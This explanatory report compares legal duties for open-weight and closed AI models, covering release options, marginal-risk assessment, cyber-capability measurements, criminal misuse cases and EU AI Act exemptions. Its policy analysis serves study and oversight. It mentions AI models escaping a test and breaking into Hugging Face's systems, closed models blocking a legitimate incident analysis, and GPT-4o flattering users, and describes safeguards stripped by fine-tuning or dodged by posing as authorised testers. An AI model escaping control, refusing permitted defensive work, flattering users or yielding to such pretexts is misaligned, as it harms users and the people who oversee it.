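# Different duties for open-weight and closed AI models: documentation, audits, red-team access and pre-release testing

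## Open and closed models, and what a developer can still do after release

The developer of a closed AI model keeps it on computers it controls and lets people use it through a website, an app or a paid connection. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and Fable, from Anthropic, are closed. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, are open-weight. Lawmakers have adopted or proposed duties for developers of both kinds, for instance to document a model, admit outside auditors or test for dangerous abilities before release. They disagree about whether the duties should be identical, and much of the disagreement is about what a developer can still do after release.

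The question has become more pressing as open-weight models have caught up with closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. In October 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored above GPT-6 Astra on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot said it would publish the weights on 4 November.

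### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

All of these are foundation models, meaning large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. EU law calls them general-purpose AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The training program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make later predictions better. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's help or knowledge.

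Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. A company might do this to make a model better at legal drafting or at a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the weights, so more training can overwrite it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack of this kind may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even on a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, sit outside the weights, and someone running a downloaded model can leave them out.

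"Open-weight" and "open-source" are not the same thing, though news reports often treat them as such. Open source traditionally means that the code, data and methods are public too, under a licence that lets people use, study, change and share the work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. (Legal definitions vary, and a developer's duties can depend on them.)

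### The range of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the steps between fully closed and fully open models on a scale that later writers have adapted. At the closed end, a developer uses a model only internally. The next step is a hosted service, which people use through a chat window or an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. Some APIs let customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights. A developer can also restrict a model to users it has vetted. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their models that are best at exploiting security flaws, which organisations must register to use. A more open step is to release the weights for download. At the open end, the developer also releases the data and code, as the research collective EleutherAI did with its early language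 models.

A model can move along this range. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes models, on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A developer cannot close a model again after releasing its weights.

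The developer's powers shrink along the range, while outsiders can examine more:

| Step | Monitor use | Ban users | Repair safeguards | Withdraw the model | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes, among its own staff | Yes | Yes | Only what the developer publishes or shows |
| Hosted service (app or API) | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, by closing accounts | Yes, for every user at once | Yes | Answers to queries; through some APIs, the effects of fine-tuning |
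| Vetted access | Yes, if the developer hosts the model | Yes, but a banned user keeps any copy already downloaded | Yes, if the developer hosts the model | Yes, except for downloaded copies | Vetted users: whatever the developer grants, up to the weights. Others: very little |
| Downloadable weights | No, except on its own hosted version | No, except on its own hosted version | Only by offering a new version, which users can ignore | No; it can only remove its own download page | The weights and internal workings, including after fine-tuning |
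| Full release with data and code | As for downloadable weights | As for downloadable weights | As for downloadable weights | As for downloadable weights | All of that, plus how the developer made the model and from what |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models from the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which soon had more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have offered a better version and asked people to switch.

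Governments can use a closed developer's power to withdraw a model. The US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn in June 2026, a month before Kimi K3 came out, as The Straits Times noted. A government could at most order hosting websites to delist an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues think delisting is a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, though a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. Copies soon become plentiful. In early September, the model card for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 quantized versions (compressed to run on smaller machines) and three fine-tuned ones.

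A developer can monitor use and ban users only if requests pass through its servers. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people use and modify GLM-5.3. Some developers host a model and also offer it for download, as Stability AI did with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which it ran in its own web application, according to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023). Such a developer can ban someone from the application, but that person can then download the model. A licence can forbid certain uses but may be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

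Not every "yes" in the table means "does so reliably". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can use fine-tuning APIs to override the safeguards of hosted models, and that closed developers have only a limited view of what people do with the answers. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and so has a stake in the comparison, but Casper and colleagues also cite attacks through fine-tuning APIs. Closed weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, and someone leaked the weights within 12 days. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft of the leading closed models' weights.

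### What outsiders can examine

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and internal workings. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses, can use the weights to fine-tune the model just as an attacker would. Access also matters for a third-party audit, in which an independent body assesses a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. The auditor of a closed model needs the developer's cooperation to see anything beyond the answers. Researchers who probe a closed model uninvited may lose their accounts or face legal threats, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from penalties or lawsuits if they meet stated conditions.

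Open weights make all this easier, but they do not come with a list of the training data, and nobody can repeat the training from the weights alone. Examining them also takes skill and hardware. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, far more than an ordinary laptop has. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (which parts a developer makes available) from access (who has the means to use them). A small charity may learn more about a closed model through a cheap API than about an open one it cannot run.

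### The supply chain

Most people encounter a model in a product that another company built. Suppose a software firm downloads Kimi K3 from Hugging Face, fine-tunes it on old job applications and sells the result to a supermarket chain, which uses it to rank applicants. Moonshot is the model's provider, Hugging Face is the hosting platform, the software firm is the downstream provider, and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

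Now suppose Moonshot discovers a flaw in the model. It can publish corrected weights, but the supermarket will keep using the flawed version until the software firm notices the new weights, downloads them and repeats its fine-tuning. If the firm had built on a closed model through an API, the developer could have fixed the flaw on its own servers.

An open model can pass through several companies before it reaches users. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI offers Kimi K3 to Microsoft's cloud customers on a Microsoft platform. Companies that run an open model for others have some of the powers its developer gave up, because they can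 monitor their own customers and cut them off. Tse and colleagues regard such checks by platforms and deployers as the main controls left after release. These checks are weaker than a closed developer's because banned customers can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

### Two meanings of "high risk"

In debates about these duties, people often confuse two meanings of "high risk". One is that a system has a sensitive use. The EU AI Act applies the term "high-risk system" to AI systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The supermarket's ranking tool is high-risk in this sense, even if the model inside it has modest capabilities, because it could unfairly deprive people of jobs.

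It can also refer to a dangerous capability, such as skill at carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was well behind both at turning flaws into working attacks. A model like this can be dangerous without anyone building it into a product. The EU AI Act has a separate category, systemic-risk models, for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10^25 operations.

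US state lawmakers have also treated the two separately. By mid-2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, Colorado had enacted a duty of care for developers and deployers of systems that make decisions about people. Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require frontier developers to publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo yearly third-party audits.

Each meaning calls for different duties. For a sensitive use, the main ones are to document the system, check its decisions for discrimination and keep a person answerable for them. These fall mostly on the downstream provider and the deployer, who know what the system is for. Moonshot, for example, has no way of knowing that a supermarket is ranking job applicants with its model. Whether the underlying model is open or closed matters less here, although it affects how much the downstream provider and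 the deployer can find out about the model. For a dangerous capability, the main duty is pre-release evaluation, which means testing for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the model or its weights become available. Red-teaming, government review and protecting the weights from theft belong here too. Openness matters a great deal for these duties, which fall on the model's provider because a deployer such as a supermarket can do little about a model's skill at hacking.

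### The same duty on each kind of model

Some duties are useful for both kinds of model. A summary of the training data gives outsiders new information in either case, because publishing weights does not reveal the data. Testing before release is also useful for both, but it needs to be more thorough for an open-weight model. The tests need to cover what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the model if the tests miss something. How strict the tests should be depends partly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible.

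Other duties work for only one kind of model. Closed models lack outside scrutiny, so requiring developers to give qualified researchers access to the weights could reveal a lot about GPT-6 Astra. It would add nothing for Kimi K3, whose weights those researchers can already download. A rule that developers must watch for misuse and suspend offenders also works only where the developer runs the model. OpenAI can comply because requests arrive on its own servers. Moonshot can comply for customers of its own service, but it can't monitor or suspend people who run downloaded copies of the model elsewhere.

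## How much misuse and how much scrutiny open weights add

People who want stricter duties for open-weight models usually argue that publishing weights helps criminals, while those who want lighter duties argue that it helps researchers, defenders and small companies. Both arguments depend on how much a release adds to what people already have. A model that explains how to commit a crime adds little if a search engine already gives the same explanation. Researchers likewise gain little from being able to inspect a new model if they already have one just like it.

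### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the first half of this thought into a test, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. The assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time. Fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent, are one of the two cases they work through:

1. **Threat.** Who would do what, and with what resources? Here the culprits are mostly individuals and online groups, and they target people they know as well as public figures.
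2. **Existing risk.** People were making such images with Photoshop long before open image models existed, and a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000.
3. **Existing defences.** Social media platforms can take the images down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between them.
4. **Added risk.** Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. Once someone shares the tuned model, people with no special skill can use it. The developer of a closed model can block such requests.
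5. **Ease of defence.** Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone, so nobody can take them out of circulation. Platforms can still go after the specially tuned versions and the images themselves.

A sixth step asks the assessor to state assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. In their other case, the automated search for software flaws, they judged the added risk low because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open one. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against their steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. The gaps did not make those six studies wrong, but the studies could not show that open models had increased the danger. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues write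 that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

The test comes down to a subtraction:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Suppose criminals try to break into small firms, and each success does $100,000 of damage. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented scenario | Attempts a year | Success rate | Break-ins | Damage |
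|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $5.0 million |
| Hosted service only | 1,200 | 4.5% | 54 | $5.4 million |
| Weights published, firms do nothing | 1,500 | 6% | 90 | $9.0 million |
| Weights published, firms use the model to fix their own flaws | 1,500 | 4% | 60 | $6.0 million |

The release adds $4 million a year if firms carry on as before, but only $1 million if they respond. Publishing the weights adds $0.6 million if the developer would otherwise have offered the model as a hosted service, because some criminals would have abused that service anyway. A police force that counted break-ins involving the new model might report as many as 60, although the release caused only 10 of them.

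Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about its marginal risk if they use different baselines. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, and warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since the safeguards on hosted models also fail. They admit that the test cannot weigh added risk against added benefit, and that it covers only the kinds of misuse someone has already thought of.

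### Small increments and a rising baseline

Each new model also becomes part of the baseline for the next. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog in slowly heating water, because many small increases can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. In the invented example, ten releases that each added $1 million would raise the yearly damage from $5 million to $15 million. The first would raise it by 20% and the tenth by only about 7%, so each release would look less harmful than the one before.

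The same edition also gives the counterargument that defences improve too. If firms patch faster and banks get better at spotting fraud, the added risk can stay low while models become more capable. That is possible, but it depends on defenders, and a developer can't learn how fast hospitals install updates by testing its own model. An assessor could guard against small increases in risk adding up by comparing each release with a fixed limit on total harm as well as with last month's models.

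A comparison made on release day can also go out of date because the model itself can change. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model known for its reasoning. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get past a model's refusals with prompts, and later fine-tuning can weaken the refusals further. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change, such as when a model gains new tools.

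### How far open models trail closed ones

One part of the subtraction, how long closed models have been able to do what an open model can do now, is fairly easy to measure for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a measurement of this lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

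The first test had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A technical person with little security knowledge could do 18 of them, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

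The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, each building on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute averaged the models' progress over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | 70 narrow tasks | 32-step attack | Cost of a full run of the attack |
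|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, which came out just under 7 months earlier | About $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, which came out 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier | About $1.19, against the same $85 |

AISI sums this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it found in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not the best even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on that test must have been longer than seven months.

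But an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 was smaller, at $15.17 against $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models on other companies' services, so its actual costs may have differed. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who just asked again when V4-Pro refused a task, as it sometimes did.

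The institute acknowledges several limits to the study. Its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It has fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the 7-month figure as weaker evidence than the 4-month one. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. They made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly. The results apply only to cyber skills, not to other areas such as biology.

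AISI also declined to predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Evidence from other tests is mixed. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models only one or two months older, but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. In a joint UK-US test, Kimi K3 scored above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models, according to the policy group Aspen Digital. Closed models have also kept improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 UK officials announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network. The July figure may already be too high or too low.

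GLM-5.2 gave attackers roughly the skill that Anthropic's customers could already buy in February. Its marginal risk comes from letting attackers use that skill without anyone watching and at a lower price. How much that matters depends on how well closed developers catch criminals among their customers.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which the government can examine some frontier models for up to 30 days before release, which is between a seventh and a quarter of the lag. Thirty days may be enough to find out what a model can do, but fixing software flaws often takes longer. Aspen Digital reports a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. It also reports that Anthropic, scanning open-source software with Mythos Preview, had told maintainers of an estimated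 530 serious flaws by 22 May, of which only 75 had been patched by then. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Most of the patching would therefore have to happen after the review, in the months before an open model catches up. Reviewing American closed models also would not delay the release of open models from China.

### What attackers have actually done

Events have since weakened Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on automated flaw-finding. By the autumn of 2026 there were public cases of criminals using open-weight models for it, many of them involving ARTEX, a free program that a developer released in July for legitimate security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own. The user connects it to one and sets a goal, and its agents look for weaknesses, break in and copy data with little further help. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026)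 links it to the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms, and to an attack through a backup service that gave access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies still circulate, much as copies of withdrawn weights would.

ARTEX works with Claude and GPT as well as with DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators have analysed. The FBI says this is because the models are capable and fairly cheap, and show no reluctance when the user describes an attack as a security test.

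The security engineer Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, takes this as proof that suspending accounts no longer works as a control. He points out that the best-known successes against AI-assisted hackers, including OpenAI's disruption of more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025, depended on the hackers being customers of an AI provider. He is right about attackers who run the weights themselves. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models, and the FBI describes ARTEX as a program that connects to outside model providers. If the attackers rented DeepSeek Flash from its developer or another host, that company could have cut them off. The evidence on the South Korean attacks doesn't show whether they rented the model or ran it themselves.

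Vehent cites two other cases from Google's threat researchers that show the difference. In 2025, malware from the hacking group APT28 sent prompts to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face, which could block them. A China-linked group instead ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had already broken into, where no model provider could monitor the requests. Only the second kind of attack needs downloadable weights.

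The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks with tools like ARTEX. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine these tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is good evidence that criminals find open models useful. It does not show how much of the rise is due to open weights, because the NCSC groups open models with resellers, which supply access to hosted models. ARTEX was also only about two months old when the rise began, so better tools might have produced much of the increase with closed models alone.

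Criminals use closed models too. The security firm CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August 2026. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. All four got past the safeguards, often by claiming to be authorised testers. One group compromised at least 15 organisations in its attacks on Argentine health care. The sample is unusual because CrowdStrike could study these groups only after they had left their own servers exposed. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

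None of this means that closed models are more dangerous than open ones, because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Anthropic can see what its customers do, stop some of them and publish an account afterwards. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes the company's September 2026 threat report, which covers operations it disrupted, including a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations. No developer can write such a report about downloaded copies of its model. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's figures probably understate what the most skilled attackers are doing.

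In the invented example, police investigators can count the 60 break-ins with the new model, but it is much harder for them to find out that there would have been 50 without it.

The evidence on ease of defence is somewhat clearer. The NCSC says that attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports the hopeful reply to the frog problem only if organisations follow good practice, and many had left known flaws unpatched for years. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's account, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

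### What open weights make possible

It is useful to assess benefits the same way, by counting only what people can do with a new set of public weights that they couldn't do with a closed model's API or existing open models.

Safety research is the clearest case, because studying how a model arrives at an answer requires white-box access. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on having weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed model's safeguards can prevent legitimate studies. One team they cite used a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including the abuse they post, because most closed models would have suppressed the abusive posts.

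Downloaded weights also stay the same. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and outsiders can then no longer repeat experiments that used them. Businesses similarly worry about products that depend on a model they cannot keep. Aspen Digital notes that after the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, organisations had to plan for suddenly losing access to a closed model.

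Private hosting matters most to organisations with sensitive data. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and fine-tune it on patient records without sending the records to another company. Some developers of closed models let customers opt out of data collection, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that these developers' practices are not always transparent.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into its systems, Hugging Face asked commercial closed models for help analysing the attack. Their safeguards blocked the requests, presumably because analysing an intrusion looks much like carrying one out. Hugging Face's staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, as Aspen Digital recounts. AISI had just found that model to be unusually good at hacking, and here it was used for defence. However, this is one incident,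 and closed developers could have met the same need by approving incident responders in advance.

Open weights can help competition partly by saving companies money. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024, which a small company could avoid by downloading them. Open models have since become cheap to use, at 28 cents a task for V4-Pro by AISI's figure, though criminals benefit from the saving too. Open weights do less for competition further up the supply chain, where a few companies dominate the supply of chips. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, other countries would use Chinese ones, which Hedlin expects to be less safe. This argument assumes that someone will publish weights and addresses who should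 do so.

The claim that public weights lead to better scrutiny is harder to assess. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index in which the developers of major open models were generally more transparent than their closed rivals. But the index compares companies, and a company can publish more about its model without releasing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues also point to a long history of outsiders, often from groups that a technology harmed, finding problems that developers had missed. That history supports outside scrutiny in general, and outsiders can do some of it by testing a working product without access to the weights.

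Public weights helped researchers study how fine-tuning removes refusals, though they could also study this through fine-tuning APIs. Weights alone are not enough to answer some questions. Researchers need the training data to tell whether a model amplified a bias or merely copied it. They also need to know what was in the data before they can trust a high test score, because the training data may have included the answers.

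Kapoor and colleagues called the benefits of openness "theoretical" in 2024 and asked for research to confirm them. A useful study would count the flaws that outsiders found through public weights, estimate how many they could have found through an API, and check how many were later fixed.

The benefits and risks of open weights may come from different models. A researcher studying how neural networks represent facts can learn a good deal from a two-year-old model, and publishing a much stronger one may add little to that research. The newest and strongest releases probably add the most risk of cyberattack. But defenders sometimes need those models too. Hugging Face was dealing with an attack by some of the most capable models, and an old open-weight model might not have helped much.

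## How the law defines an open model and what it excuses

The EU AI Act is the most detailed law so far to give open and closed models different duties. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and they excuse providers of open-source models from some of the paperwork. The Act states the conditions in a few lines, and most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and is the only body that can enforce these rules against model providers.

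The Commission's AI Office has since issued answers to common questions about the rules, including questions on open-source models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. (The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines 18 July 2026 instead of 18 July 2025, probably by mistake.)

### What the exemption covers

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
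|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

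Article 53(2) of the Act lifts the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative. Lawmakers reasoned that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use already makes a model fairly transparent. The copyright policy and the training summary remain mandatory because, as the Commission points out, releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data the provider used or whether it respected copyright.

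The Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, as opposed to models. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that this exemption does not cover high-risk systems. So a software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants could not avoid its duties by publishing the tool under an open licence.

### Which models the rules cover

A provider has to work out whether it has a general-purpose model at all. The Commission's indicator is that training used more than 10^23 operations and that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A common approximation for language models is:

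*training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data*

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 1 billion weights trained on the same data falls below it, at 2.4 × 10^22.

The line is not absolute. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model below the line can still count. The Commission's draft had put the threshold at 10^22, as the law firm DLA Piper notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples of smaller models, which came from non-commercial research groups, were unrepresentative. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not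 sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

Giving a model away does not take it outside the Act. A company that uploads weights for free download in the course of its business has placed the model on the EU market and is its provider, not the website that hosts the files. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house may not take it outside the Act either. Under the guidelines, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others.

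However, if a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any distribution or use of its model in the EU, a downstream firm that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. If Moonshot had excluded the EU in this way, the software firm would owe the Commission documentation for Kimi K3, even though it did not train the model. The exclusion would probably also disqualify the licence as open source, because it stops people from using and sharing the model freely.

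### Licence, publication and payment

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. Common software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do this. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires large companies to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get one.

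An open model can come with some conditions. The provider can ask for credit, or require people who pass the model on to use the same terms. It can verify users' identities for security reasons if it does not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. It can also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and objective. The Commission is more lenient about such bans than the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software and does not accept limits on what people use the software for.

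The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product. The provider does not have to publish the training data or training code. inno3's *Open source and AI* calls this a "minimalist" definition because it does not ensure that anyone could see the data or reproduce the model.

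The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI requires more than the AI Act does. Developers must release the training code and a detailed description of the data, though not always the data itself. A model can therefore be open source under the AI Act but not under the Initiative's definition. Some open-source advocates thought even the Initiative's definition was too weak, because nobody can repeat the training without the data. A stricter EU definition would have left few leading open-weight models eligible for the exemption, because their developers rarely publish the training data.

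Finally, the provider must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission treats a model as monetised if people can access it only through the provider's own paid or advertising-funded website, if they have to buy support to get it, or if it is free for academics but not for commercial users. Collecting users' personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the provider needs the data purely for security. Providers may charge for optional extras, so a company can probably sell a hosted version and keep the exemption, provided the free weights work without it.

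### Where the exemption ends

The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, which have capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Osborne cites Epoch AI's count of 25 models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in February 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

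Publishing a model can partly replace describing it, but not testing it for dangerous capabilities or reducing its risks, which is why the extra duties apply to open models too. This reasoning does not account for the documentation duties, which also apply to open models that pose systemic risk. The Commission says only that an open licence is not enough to excuse the providers of such models. Presumably the AI Office needs the documents to check a provider's account of the risks, and a representative in the EU to whom it can send questions.

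A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since providers plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training begins, possibly long before the provider decides whether to publish the weights.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot use the model's safeguards, however good, to argue for an exception, although they count towards the separate duty to reduce risk. This rule applies to closed models too, but it makes particular sense for open ones because users can remove the safeguards.

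The standard also rises as the best models improve, because the Commission does not tie "the most advanced models" to a fixed level of ability. The developer of an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by several months might argue that the model no longer belongs in the category. The argument could fail, because the Commission also considers how far the training went past 10^25 operations. If it succeeded, the model would leave the category with the same hacking ability it had at release.

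### Three models put through the test

The models below are invented. The restricted licence requires companies with more than 10 million users to pay.

| | Small model, permissive licence | Small model, restricted licence | Large model, permissive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 billion | 7 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training operations | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
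| General-purpose model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free and open licence? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weights, architecture and usage information public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free of charge? | Yes | No, not for large companies | Yes |
| Systemic risk presumed? | No | No | Yes |
| Duties | Copyright policy and training summary | Those two, plus documentation, information for downstream providers and, if based abroad, a representative | All of these, plus the systemic-risk duties |

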